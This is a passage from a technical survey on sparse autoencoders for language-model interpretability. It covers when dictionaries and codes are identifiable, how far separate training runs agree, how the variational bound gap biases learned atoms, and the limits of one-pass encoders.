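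For example, any two of the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) are linearly independent, but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3. Codes with one active latent are therefore unique, but codes with two are not, because the activation (0.6, 0.8) could be the third atom alone or 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second.

The spark says nothing about noise, which can make nearly dependent sets of atoms impossible to distinguish. The restricted isometry property is a stronger condition that deals with this. It requires

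(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most 2k non-zero entries, where δ is a constant below 1. Clearly different codes must then give clearly different activations. In the two-factor example, the codes for "factor one only" and "factor two only" are a squared distance of 2 apart, but their activations are only 0.8 apart, so δ is at least 0.6.

Neither condition is practical to check on a large dictionary, because there are too many subsets of atoms to test. Random Gaussian dictionaries satisfy the restricted isometry property with high probability if the space has enough dimensions, but this guarantee doesn't cover trained dictionaries, which are not random.

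*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares how many dimensions linear and nonlinear methods need to recover the factors. With m factors of which k are active, nonlinear algorithms need on the order of k ln(m/k) dimensions. A linear readout needs on the order of (k²/ln k) ln(m/k), even if small errors are allowed. For a million factors with 100 active at once, setting the unknown constants in these formulas to 1 gives about 920 dimensions for nonlinear algorithms and 20,000 for a linear readout. A typical hidden size of 4,096 lies between the two, so a factor can have its own direction in activation space and still be out of reach of a linear readout. These figures show how the requirements grow and are not exact thresholds.

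### Unique dictionaries

In practice the dictionary D is unknown too. Without sparsity, the data could not determine it, because for any invertible matrix M, the dictionary DM with codes M⁻¹z gives the same activations as D with codes z. But M⁻¹z usually has many non-zero entries, so requiring sparse codes rules out almost every M.

For example, in three dimensions with two factors active at a time, each pair of factors spans a plane, and all the activations lie on these planes. The plane for factors one and two meets the plane for factors one and three in a line along the direction of factor one. For the general case, Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite a 2015 theorem by Hillar and Sommer showing that sufficiently sparse and diverse codes determine the dictionary. Squires and Ravikumar prove a version that requires the spark to exceed 2k, every combination of k factors to occur, and the strengths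 to vary freely.

Real activations do not meet these conditions. Even with three active latents out of 65,536, the possible combinations far outnumber the few billion tokens in a training set. The proof also assumes no noise and a known number of factors.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) drop the last of these assumptions. They suppose that activations are exact sparse combinations of "atomic" factors and that these factors occur in rich enough combinations, and they consider only dictionaries that satisfy one side of the restricted isometry property. They prove that no other exact dictionary can use fewer active latents per input, and that any exact dictionary with fewer atoms must use at least twice as many active latents on some input. They also prove that a dictionary that is too small still recovers the most common factors. If the frequency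 of the nth most common factor falls as 1/n², the number of factors guaranteed to be recovered is proportional to the square root of the dictionary's width, so quadrupling the width doubles that number. In their simulations, far more factors were recoverable than the theorem guarantees.

Hierarchies break uniqueness in a particular way. Suppose that "golden retriever" is active only when "dog" is, with directions r and d and strengths z_r and z_d. Then, for any number c ≥ 0,

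z_d d + z_r r = (z_d + c z_r) d + z_r (r − c d).

The right-hand side uses a different direction for "golden retriever", but each latent is active on the same inputs as before. So the data determine when the two factors are present, but not the direction of the more specific one.

### Comparing two runs

Nobody can verify all these conditions for a real model, but one consequence can be tested. If the data determine the dictionary and training finds the best solution, separate runs must agree. Researchers can test this by training twice with different random seeds, pairing the latents across the two runs, and measuring how similar the pairs are. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

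Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained Top-K autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of a multilayer perceptron in Pythia 160M. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They paired latents across runs once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Two runs shared only 42% of their latents. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine Pythia runs, about 35% of the latents in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

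Some of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret, so a single run misses some interpretable patterns. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given that description could predict when the latent was active with 86.5% accuracy, but the most similar latent in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10.

Agreement looks better under a measure that averages similarity over all matched pairs instead of counting those above a threshold. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report an average of 0.80 for Top-K autoencoders on language model activations. The shared fraction can still be low, since this average can combine many near-perfect pairs with many poor ones. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in wider dictionaries and in those with more active latents. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026),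 concludes that often fewer than half of the latents reappear when the seed changes, and that the frequent and semantically clear ones tend to be the most stable.

Disagreement between runs could mean that they had too little data, that training got stuck in poor solutions, or that the best solution is not unique. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of the amount of data. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with different numbers of tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million, using the same criterion as Paulo and Belrose. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the reference, but only 2% of latents matched. With 50 million, 29% matched. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary's latents would stay the same with more data.

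More data does not entirely remove the disagreement between seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 Top-K autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds and matched latents by decoder direction alone. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10%, the unstable latents, reappeared in at most 5%. When they extended training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

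The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Removing randomly chosen unstable latents harmed GPT-2's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Delisle and Tan's mutually cancelling latents are an exception.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that much of the instability is a local version of the rotation problem. The unstable latents in one run span nearly the same subspace as those in another, although the individual directions differ. To show that this can happen, they created synthetic activations in 32 dimensions from 100 factors, 20 of which had directions in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most three and codes that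 use two of these factors are not unique.

The evidence from GPT-2 itself is less clear-cut. The unstable latents had an effective dimension of 59–65% of the whole space, which is lower than the stable latents' 80% or so but still much larger than a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that some latents may be unstable for other reasons.

### An autoencoder designed to be identifiable

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, turn agreement between runs into a definition. Let f and f′ be the encoders of two autoencoders trained independently on unlimited data, and D and D′ their dictionaries. The model is nearly identifiable if there is a reordering of the latents Π, possibly with changes of sign, such that

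‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every x, and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D,

where ε_z and ε_D are small errors. The definition covers codes as well as dictionaries because agreement on the dictionary does not guarantee agreement on the codes. Nelson and colleagues prove this with a dictionary that has four atoms in one plane. Two of the atoms can reconstruct any activation in the plane, and so can the other two. Two encoders could therefore share the dictionary and reconstruct equally well, but disagree about which latents are active.

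They identify three obstacles to identifiability and propose a change for each:

- **Codes cannot be negative.** A ReLU or Top-K autoencoder often learns two nearly opposite atoms for a factor that varies in both directions. This uses up capacity, and the near-dependence of the two atoms violates the conditions for unique codes. Their replacement, AbsTopK, keeps the K entries that are largest in absolute value, along with their signs.
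- **Atoms that are active together may overlap too much.** Nelson and colleagues relax the restricted isometry property so that it applies only to sets of latents that occur in the data. They add a penalty on the 2K atoms with the largest raw values for each input, equal to the average of (λᵢ − 1)², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between these atoms. It is zero if the atoms are perpendicular and 0.36 for two atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.6.
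- **The encoder may be too simple.** A single pass may not be enough to compute the right code, even for a known dictionary. The new encoder repeats the step z ← AbsTopK(Sz + W(x − b)) five times, starting from zero. The learned matrix S allows each latent to take account of the others that are already active.

iSAE makes the first two changes, and iSAE-ME makes all three. Nelson and colleagues prove that if two autoencoders reconstruct well, satisfy the relaxed isometry condition and have sufficiently varied codes, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree. The disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. When they later formalised the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, they found that their assumption about varied codes was too weak, so they strengthened it and repaired the proof.

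They tested the changes on synthetic data with 4,096 factors in 768 dimensions, and on activations from Pythia 160M with a dictionary of the same size and 40 active latents. In the table, code overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. Code difference is the distance between the two codes divided by their average length.

| Data and model | Reconstruction error | Code overlap | Code difference | Dictionary similarity |
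|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, Top-K | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.882 | 0.606 |
| Synthetic, AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.557 | 0.935 |
| Synthetic, iSAE | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.558 | 0.933 |
| Synthetic, iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.020 | 0.999 |
| Pythia, Top-K | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.492 | 0.813 |
| Pythia, AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.212 | 0.873 |
| Pythia, iSAE | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.256 | 0.858 |
| Pythia, iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.297 | 0.797 |

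The full method was almost perfectly stable on synthetic data whose factors had random directions and independent strengths, conditions that suit the theory. Its code overlap fell to 0.873 when the directions were drawn from clusters instead. AbsTopK learned a stable dictionary on the random directions, but its codes overlapped by only 0.487. The overlap rose to 0.914 when Nelson and colleagues kept this dictionary and computed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, which solves each input separately. The encoder was therefore the main obstacle in this case.

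The results on Pythia are quite different. The full method reconstructs best and has a lower code difference than plain Top-K, but its code overlap and dictionary similarity are also lower. AbsTopK alone gives the most stable results. The codes agree less with orthogonal matching pursuit (0.398) than with the trained AbsTopK encoder (0.631). On DINOv2 activations, the full method again has the lowest code overlap and dictionary similarity.

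Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mainly to optimisation, and note that the dictionary may also be too small. Activations may also not be sparse sums of fixed directions, in which case better optimisation might not help. The theorem's guarantee becomes tight only when the reconstruction error is close to zero, so it is little reassurance here. More stable autoencoders were also no better at finding known concepts. All four scored between 0.906 and 0.909 in a test that predicts labelled concepts from a few latents.

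### Stability and truth

If two runs disagree about a factor, at least one of them is wrong. The usual threshold for agreement, a cosine similarity of 0.7, is lenient. Two directions that just meet it are about 46 degrees apart, so at least one must be about 23 degrees or more from any single true direction.

Stability across seeds is some evidence that a method has found structure in the activations. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatically generated descriptions of the latents could still score well, but hardly any latents were stable. Song and colleagues found that, on synthetic data, agreement between runs was a reliable proxy for recovery of the true factors.

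But a method can give the same wrong answer every time. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, has no random seed to vary. Given enough data from the Gaussian example above, it always returns (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.45, 0.89). Neither is one of the original directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

The training objective can produce the same kind of consistent error in sparse autoencoders. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves that under an L1 penalty an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only when another one is. Suppose that a network represents "dog" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for "golden retriever". With these two atoms, a golden retriever has the code (1, 1) and an L1 penalty of 2. If the dictionary instead has an atom for the combination, (0.71, 0.71), one latent with strength 1.41 gives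 the same reconstruction and reduces the penalty to 1.41. The "dog" latent is then inactive on golden retrievers. Every well-trained run would make this substitution, even though the network in the example represents "dog" in both cases.

The objective also affects how stable the results are. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, at similar sparsity, 81% of latents were stable in ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, compared with 52% for Top-K. But the ReLU autoencoders were less accurate, explaining 83% of the variance compared with 89% for Top-K.

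A harder test is to change the data or the width of the dictionary as well as the seed. Peng and colleagues tried this on two embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 atoms had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 atoms. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15%, and usually none, for principal component analysis. Latents for broad categories can disappear as dictionaries grow, but here they were easiest to find in the largest ones.

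Peng and colleagues interpret these results as support for the view that atomic factors exist and that larger dictionaries will continue to reveal them. Dorrell does not assume that such factors exist and reaches a conflicting conclusion: in the limit of an extremely wide dictionary, the L1 objective keeps dividing the data until each activation direction has its own latent. The two accounts differ partly because Peng and colleagues limit the number of active latents and exclude dictionaries whose atoms overlap too much.

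## How the gap between the bound and the likelihood changes what is learned

Identifiability theorems describe the dictionary that maximises the likelihood given unlimited data. Variational training instead maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which can peak at a different dictionary. A method can therefore learn the wrong factors even when the data are sufficient to identify the right ones. Whether it does depends on how the gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO varies across dictionaries.

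### The two parts of the gap

For a fixed model and one activation x, let L(q) be the ELBO under an approximate posterior q. Let q* be the best member of the variational family for that activation, and q′ the member that a shared encoder returns. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the gap as

log p(x) − L(q′) = [log p(x) − L(q*)] + [L(q*) − L(q′)].

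The approximation gap, log p(x) − L(q*), results from restricting the family and equals the KL divergence from q* to the true posterior. The amortisation gap, L(q*) − L(q′), is the additional gap that results from predicting q with one network instead of optimising it for each activation.

In the earlier example with two on-off factors, the log-likelihood was −2.06 and the best mean-field approximation reached a bound of −2.28, so the approximation gap is 0.22. That approximation gives the factors overconfident probabilities of 0.85 and 0.01. If an encoder instead returns their exact posterior probabilities, 0.68 and 0.21, the bound falls to −2.61, which adds an amortisation gap of 0.33. The bound is lower because the encoder treats the factors as independent and so gives a 14% probability to both being on, while the posterior gives only 0.3%. The gap measures error in the joint distribution,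 so a smaller gap does not always mean better probabilities for individual latents.

Cremer and colleagues measured both parts in variational autoencoders with 50 latents, trained on images of digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and simplified photographs (CIFAR-10 with one bit per colour channel). The table gives the gaps in nats (natural-log units) for a factorised Gaussian posterior.

| Images | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap |
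|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 | 14.75 | 37.47 |

On the harder datasets, the encoder was a larger source of error than the variational family, though much of the research at the time aimed at more flexible families. Increasing the encoder's hidden layers from 200 to 500 units cut the amortisation gap on Fashion-MNIST to 3.09 nats. When a trained MNIST decoder was kept and its encoder replaced with a purely linear one, the amortisation gap was 43.22 nats and the approximation gap was 1.91. Adding a normalising flow, which reshapes a Gaussian through a series of invertible maps, reduced the amortisation gap to 12.86. Flows are meant to make the family more flexible, but their extra weights also help the encoder.

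A bigger encoder can do worse if it overfits. Cremer and colleagues found that the encoder overfitted more than the decoder, and *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that limiting the encoder's capacity can stop both from overfitting. Overfitting should matter less with billions of activations, except perhaps for factors that occur in very few of them.

### When amortisation costs nothing

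An encoder can match per-input inference only if a single function takes every activation to its optimal q. Margossian and Blei (2024), in *Amortized Variational Inference: When and Why?*, asked which models have such a function. They proved that it exists for every simple hierarchical model, which has the form

p(θ) ∏ₙ p(zₙ|θ) p(xₙ|zₙ, θ),

and that no broader class of models guarantees it. Here θ stands for shared parameters such as the dictionary. Each activation has its own latents, and activations are related only through θ, so two identical activations must have the same optimal q. The encoder must also be flexible enough to represent the function.

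Models that treat token positions as independent meet the condition on the model. With a linear decoder and standard normal latents, even a linear encoder is flexible enough, because the posterior mean is (DᵀD + σ²I)⁻¹Dᵀx and the variances are the same for every activation. With on-off latents, the optimal probabilities depend on one another, and the usual one-pass encoder can't generally compute them.

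In a simulation with 10,000 observations and one latent variable for each, Margossian and Blei's linear encoder used three parameters, compared with 20,000 for per-input inference, and reached the same bound about ten times faster. On 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, an encoder with hidden layers of 64 units also matched per-image optimisation. But amortised training was more sensitive to the random seed, and in one nonlinear example some runs had not converged after 20,000 iterations.

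A prior that links positions can prevent an encoder that sees only the current position from closing the gap. In one model where each latent depends on the previous observation, an encoder that received both observations closed the gap with hidden layers of 4 units, but one that received only the current observation left a gap even with 20. In a hidden Markov model, where each latent depends on the previous latent, the encoder may need the whole sequence. *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) lists published sequence models whose encoders receive only part of the sequence. A temporal or spatial prior on the latent factors of activations therefore needs an encoder with access to neighbouring positions, such as the attention-based one in Spatial-SAE.

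Margossian and Blei also suggest checking the encoder after training by running a few steps of per-input optimisation, starting from its output for each input. If the bound rises, the encoder may be too weak, although training may also have stopped at a local optimum. If the bound does not rise, there may still be a gap that would take many more steps to reveal.

### Why the slope of the gap matters

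Averaged over the data, the training objective is

bound(θ) = log-likelihood(θ) − gap(θ).

At the parameters that maximise the likelihood, the log-likelihood has zero slope. If the gap has a slope there, a small step that reduces the gap raises the bound. A large gap that is the same for all parameters therefore does not change the solution, but a small gap that varies steeply can move it a long way. Training favours models whose posteriors suit the variational family and, if it uses an encoder, models whose posteriors are easy to predict. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (2019) describes a large amortisation gap as a further departure from maximum likelihood.

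In some settings the bias disappears with enough data. *Bayesian Model Selection via Mean-Field Variational Approximation* (2023) proves that the difference between a mean-field bound and the log-likelihood of a whole dataset can approach a constant as the dataset grows. The better model's advantage keeps growing, so it eventually outweighs the constant, and the bound selects the same model as the BIC, a standard criterion. But approximating each activation's own latents adds a gap for every activation, so the total gap grows as fast as the log-likelihood and more data does not remove the bias.

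### Two overlapping atoms

A small linear model shows the size of the effect. Take two atoms of unit length with cosine similarity c, standard normal latents and noise variance 0.1. For any activation, the posterior is Gaussian, and its precision matrix (the inverse of its covariance) is

I + DᵀD/0.1 = [a, b; b, a], with a = 11 and b = 10c.

The best mean-field Gaussian has the correct means, but it drops the off-diagonal entries, so each of its variances is 1/11. The correct variance is a/(a² − b²), which is 0.275 when c is 0.9. The approximation gap is

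½ ln(a²/(a² − b²)).

The gap between the bound and the likelihood is 0 nats when the atoms are perpendicular, 0.12 when c is 0.5 and 0.55 when c is 0.9. It doesn't depend on the activation. A linear encoder can compute this q exactly, so there is no amortisation gap.

To see what training would learn, suppose that the true cosine is c₀ and the data are unlimited. Holding both atoms at unit length removes the rotation problem for Gaussian latents, so the likelihood alone would recover c₀. The activations have variance 1.1 + c₀ along the sum of the two true atoms and 1.1 − c₀ along their difference. Apart from a constant, a model with the same two axes and cosine c has an average log-likelihood of

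−½ [ln(1.21 − c²) + (1.1 + c₀)/(1.1 + c) + (1.1 − c₀)/(1.1 − c)].

The gap is ½ ln(1.21/(1.21 − c²)). Subtracting it cancels the logarithm above, so the bound contains only the two fractions. It is highest at

c = 1.1c₀ / (1.1 + √(1.21 − c₀²)).

| True cosine | Gap at the true dictionary (nats) | Learned cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

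When the true cosine between the atoms is 0.6, maximising the bound lowers the log-likelihood by 0.05 nats in exchange for shrinking the gap by 0.13 nats. Training puts the atoms 71 degrees apart instead of the correct 53. Reducing the noise hardly helps, since the learned cosine is still 0.33 as the noise variance approaches zero. Comparing seeds would not reveal the error, and neither would measuring the gap after training, which is only 0.05 nats because training has moved the model to where the approximation works well.

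Turner, Berkes and Sahani, in *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning*, studied the same kind of model and found a bias in the same direction. When they learned the length of one atom instead of its direction, the mean-field bound made the atom too short. They note that this effect can remove atoms from a model.

They also tried an objective that uses only the most probable code, as sparse coding does. It also favoured perpendicular atoms, though they reported a smaller bias than with the mean-field objective. However, their formula for the gap in this example omits the factor of ½ that appears in their general formula. With the ½ restored and both atoms at unit length, the two objectives differ only by a constant, because the mean-field variances are 1/11 whatever the angle between the atoms, so both must select the same dictionary. An objective that ignores uncertainty about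 the latents can therefore have the same bias as one that uses a variational posterior.

The calculation assumes Gaussian latents. A different prior or dependent factors can reverse the bias, so sparse autoencoders do not always make atoms too nearly perpendicular. In the "golden retriever" example from Dorrell's proof, an L1 penalty made perpendicular atoms overlap.

### How models adapt to the approximation

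Turner and Sahani (2011), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, examined related biases in models of sequences. One example in the technical report is more relevant to sparse factors. Each observation is the sum of two latents plus noise. Each latent comes from either a narrow or a wide Gaussian with equal probability, so the difference in width controls how sparse the latents are. The approximate posterior ignores the dependence between a latent's value and the choice of Gaussian. The likelihood peaked at the true sparsity, but the bound peaked at zero sparsity, where both latents are Gaussian. That mistake would be damaging in dictionary learning, because factor directions are identifiable only if the latents are not Gaussian.

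Cremer and colleagues also found adaptation in trained image models. They trained one model on Fashion-MNIST with a factorised Gaussian approximate posterior and another with a flexible flow-based one, then measured how far the best factorised Gaussian for each image was from the true posterior. The average distance was 3.1 nats in the model trained with factorised Gaussians and 35 nats in the other, so the first model's decoder had evidently learned to produce posteriors that a factorised Gaussian could fit.

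The result depended on warm-up, the gradual introduction of the ELBO's entropy term during training. Without it, the distances were 1.3 and 2.9 nats, so even the model with the flexible family learned nearly Gaussian posteriors. The approximation gap on MNIST also shrank as the decoder grew, from 3.90 nats with no hidden layers to 1.83 with two and 1.63 with four, which suggests that larger decoders adapt more easily. A linear dictionary has less freedom and adapts mainly by changing its atoms.

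### When the pressure helps

In nonlinear models, where independent latents leave the factors undetermined, the same pressure can be useful. Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, studied variational autoencoders with very little decoder noise. They proved that, with the best factorised Gaussian for each input, the bound approaches

log p(x) − [Σₖ log‖∂f/∂zₖ‖ − log|det J|],

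where f is the decoder and J is the matrix of its derivatives with columns ∂f/∂zₖ. The bracket compares the lengths of these columns with the volume that they span. It is zero if the columns are perpendicular and positive otherwise. For two unit atoms it equals ½ ln(1/(1 − c²)), which is the gap from the two-atom example in the limit of no noise.

Among decoders that fit the data equally well, the bound is therefore higher for those in which each latent moves the output in a direction perpendicular to the others. If the real factors also behave this way, maximising the bound can select the right decoder. In experiments on synthetic data and images, Reizinger and colleagues found that variational autoencoders recovered the true factors when this assumption held.

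Their proof requires as many latents as dimensions, which rules out superposition. The directions then cannot all be perpendicular, and the gap can't reach zero. Consider 65,536 unit atoms in 4,096 dimensions, again with standard normal latents and noise variance 0.1. However one arranges the atoms, the mean-field gap is at least

½ (65,536 ln 11 − 4,096 ln 161) ≈ 68,000 nats per activation,

or about one nat per latent. A sparse prior should give a much smaller figure, because most latents would almost certainly be zero. Any overlap between atoms that are active together would still contribute.

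*Symmetric Equilibrium Learning of VAEs* (2023), citing Shekhovtsov and colleagues, reports that if the gap is zero, so that the encoder exactly matches the decoder's posterior, and the encoder and decoder both belong to exponential families (a broad class that includes Gaussian and Bernoulli distributions), the joint distribution must be a harmonium. Harmoniums are a restricted type of model whose best-known member is the restricted Boltzmann machine.

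In the on-off example, the overlap between the two atoms contributes −6z₁z₂ to the log-probability. A factorised posterior can be exact only if the prior contributes +6z₁z₂ to cancel it. Under such a prior, the odds of one factor being on are e⁶, or about 400, times higher when the other is on. But superposition works best in the opposite case, when factors with overlapping directions rarely occur together.

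### A tight bound with the wrong latents

Closing the gap would not guarantee the right latents either. If the latents are Gaussian and the atoms' lengths are also learned, the atoms (1.13, 0.57) and (−0.28, 0.57) from the discussion of rotations give the same distribution of activations as the true atoms from the earlier example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). They are also perpendicular, so their mean-field posterior is exact. They therefore reach the maximum likelihood with zero gap, even though neither atom is correct. The true atoms have the same likelihood but a gap of 0.18 nats, so their bound is lower.

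If the noise may have any covariance, a model can set both atoms to zero and let the noise produce all the variation. This model has the same likelihood as the perpendicular model, and its posterior equals the prior, so its gap is also zero. Its latents hold no information about the activation, compared with 2.2 nats in the perpendicular model. The two models have the same bound because the bound combines a reconstruction term with the divergence from the prior, and different values of these can give the same total. In practice, variational autoencoders sometimes learn latents that hold almost no information, a failure known as posterior collapse.

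### Estimating the gap

For most models one cannot compute the log-likelihood exactly, so measuring the gap requires a tighter bound than the ELBO. The importance-weighted bound uses k codes drawn from q:

L_k = E[log((1/k) Σᵢ wᵢ)], with wᵢ = p(x, zᵢ)/q(zᵢ|x).

One estimates L_k by drawing k codes, taking the logarithm of their average weight, and averaging the result over repeated draws. With k = 1, L_k is the ELBO. As k increases, L_k approaches the log-likelihood from below, so L_k minus the ELBO is a lower bound on the gap.

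For the on-off example with the best mean-field q, L_k is −2.28 with one sample, −2.24 with ten, −2.14 with a hundred and −2.06 with ten thousand. The bound improves slowly because q gives "factor two only" a probability of under 0.2%, whereas the posterior gives it about 20%. About 85% of runs with a hundred samples never draw that explanation and return roughly −2.29. Nearly all the weights in these runs are similar, which would usually suggest a reliable estimate. Cremer and colleagues warn that the variance of the weights can mislead in this way when q misses an important part of the posterior.

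Annealed importance sampling avoids dependence on the encoder by starting from the prior and moving gradually towards the posterior:

1. Draw a code from the prior and give it a weight of 1.
2. Raise a number β slightly, starting from 0, and multiply the weight by p(x|z) to the power of the increase.
3. Change the code with a Markov chain step that leaves the distribution proportional to p(z)p(x|z)^β unchanged.
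4. Repeat the last two steps until β reaches 1, then average the weights over many such chains and take the logarithm.

The average weight is an unbiased estimate of p(x), so its logarithm is too low on average. Cremer and colleagues ran 100 chains with 10,000 values of β and ten gradient steps per Markov chain step, or ten million gradient steps per image. They also computed an importance-weighted bound from 5,000 samples and kept the higher of the two estimates.

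They checked the method on simulated data, where an upper bound is also available. Drawing a code from the prior and then an image from the decoder gives an image together with an exact sample from its posterior. Running the chains backwards from that sample gives the upper bound. The two bounds were within 0.1 nats of each other on the digit and clothing models and within 1 nat on the simplified photographs. For the original CIFAR-10 images, they could not complete the check in a reasonable time. The check is relevant to real data only if the simulated data resemble the real data.

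Separating the two parts of the gap also requires L(q*), so Cremer and colleagues optimised a separate q for each of 1,000 images, or 100 for the photographs. Stopping that optimisation too early makes the approximation gap look too large and the amortisation gap too small. Underestimating the log-likelihood makes the approximation gap look too small.

### Thousands of latents

Importance weights quickly become unreliable as the number of uncertain latents grows. Suppose the weight is a product of independent terms, one per latent, each with a variance of 0.1% of its squared mean. The number of samples needed then rises by about 5% with 50 latents, but by a factor of about 3 × 10²⁸ with 65,536. Sparsity helps because latents that are certainly off add no variance, but overlapping atoms leave many possible explanations uncertain.

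Even in the two-atom Gaussian example, correlations make the mean-field q narrower than the posterior. Once the cosine between the two atoms exceeds 0.55, q is so narrow that the importance weights have infinite variance. The estimate still converges, but rare codes with very large weights dominate it.

Annealed importance sampling is less sensitive to a poor q. For a dictionary of 65,536 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, the settings of Cremer and colleagues would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ multiplications per activation, which is feasible for a small sample. The larger concern is that those settings may not be enough. Gradient steps cannot switch a discrete latent on or off. A chain that switches one latent at a time must pass through "neither" or "both" to get from "factor one only" to "factor two only". If the noise is low, these intermediate states become very improbable as β approaches 1, and the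 chain can get stuck.

On-off latents allow a simpler lower bound. The likelihood p(x) is a sum of positive terms, one for each code, so the sum over any list of codes is at most p(x). In the two-factor example, the three most probable codes already give a bound of −2.06 on log p(x). With a large dictionary, one could collect plausible codes from several searches, but would not know how much probability the list had missed. Gaussian models and mixtures of Gaussians avoid the problem because their likelihoods can be computed exactly.

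Cremer and colleagues made their measurements in nats on image models with at most 50 latents, so the sizes should not be carried over to language models. Work on sparse codes for language models has mostly used other measures. Barin-Pacela and colleagues define the amortisation gap by how accurately a method recovers the true code, and trace most of the error to the learned dictionary. Vafaii and colleagues optimise a separate factorised q for each activation of Gemma 2 2B, which avoids the amortisation gap, but the independence assumption still leaves an approximation gap. They evaluate the latents on concept detection and selective interventions, which does not measure how far the approximation has moved the dictionary atoms.

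To look for that shift without estimating any likelihood, one can generate synthetic activations from the fitted model, fit a new dictionary to them in the same way, and compare the overlaps between atoms in the two dictionaries. In the two-atom example, the cosine between the atoms would fall from 0.33 in the first fit to 0.17 in the second, which would reveal the bias even though the gap was only 0.05 nats.

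## Choosing between a one-pass encoder and per-input inference

A sparse autoencoder has an amortisation gap when its encoder, one matrix multiplication followed by one nonlinearity, cannot compute the right code. Two theorems show that in general it cannot, even when the dictionary is exactly right. One covers exact codes without noise, and the other covers posterior probabilities with noise. Neither gives the size of the error on real activations, so the case for slower, per-input inference also depends on how much computation it needs and whether the network uses the factors it finds.

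### Recovering every sparse code

Suppose that m factors share an activation space of n dimensions, with n smaller than m, and that two or more factors can be active at once. There is no noise, and the dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property, so a search over sparse codes would find the right one. O'Neill and colleagues prove that an encoder with one linear layer and a ReLU must still get some codes wrong. Their argument compares ranks:

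1. Take the m codes in which a single factor is active with strength 1. Together they form the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m.
2. The encoder receives only n numbers per activation, so the matrix of its raw values for these codes, WD, has rank at most n.
3. The ReLU might seem to make up the difference. It turns negative numbers into zeros, so WD needs only ones on the diagonal and zeros or negative numbers elsewhere, and some low-rank matrices have this form.
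4. Now activate factors i and j together. Raw values add, so latent i receives 1 plus the entry of WD in row i and column j. The correct value is 1, so that entry must be zero.
5. Repeating this for every pair makes WD the identity matrix, with rank m, which contradicts step 2.

To recover strengths exactly, each row of the encoder must be perpendicular to the directions of all the other factors. This is impossible for three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If strengths are never negative and at most two factors are active, every point in the plane has exactly one code. An encoder whose rows equal these directions gives the correct code whenever only one factor is active. When the first two are both active with strength 1, its raw values are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so it finds the right factors but halves their strengths. An exact encoder would need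 a first row perpendicular to both of the other directions, but the only such vector in the plane is the zero vector.

Step 4 also rules out exact recovery with JumpReLU and Top-K, because it depends only on the values of the active latents, and both functions leave the values they select unchanged.

The theorem does not establish how large an encoder's errors are. An encoder fails unless it recovers every possible code exactly, even if its errors are tiny or occur only on combinations that never arise. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the theorem is consistent with earlier proofs that a ReLU encoder can usually identify the active factors. Those proofs assume that the codes are random and that the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary. The theorem does not cover encoders with several layers or repeated steps.

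### Explaining away with one projection

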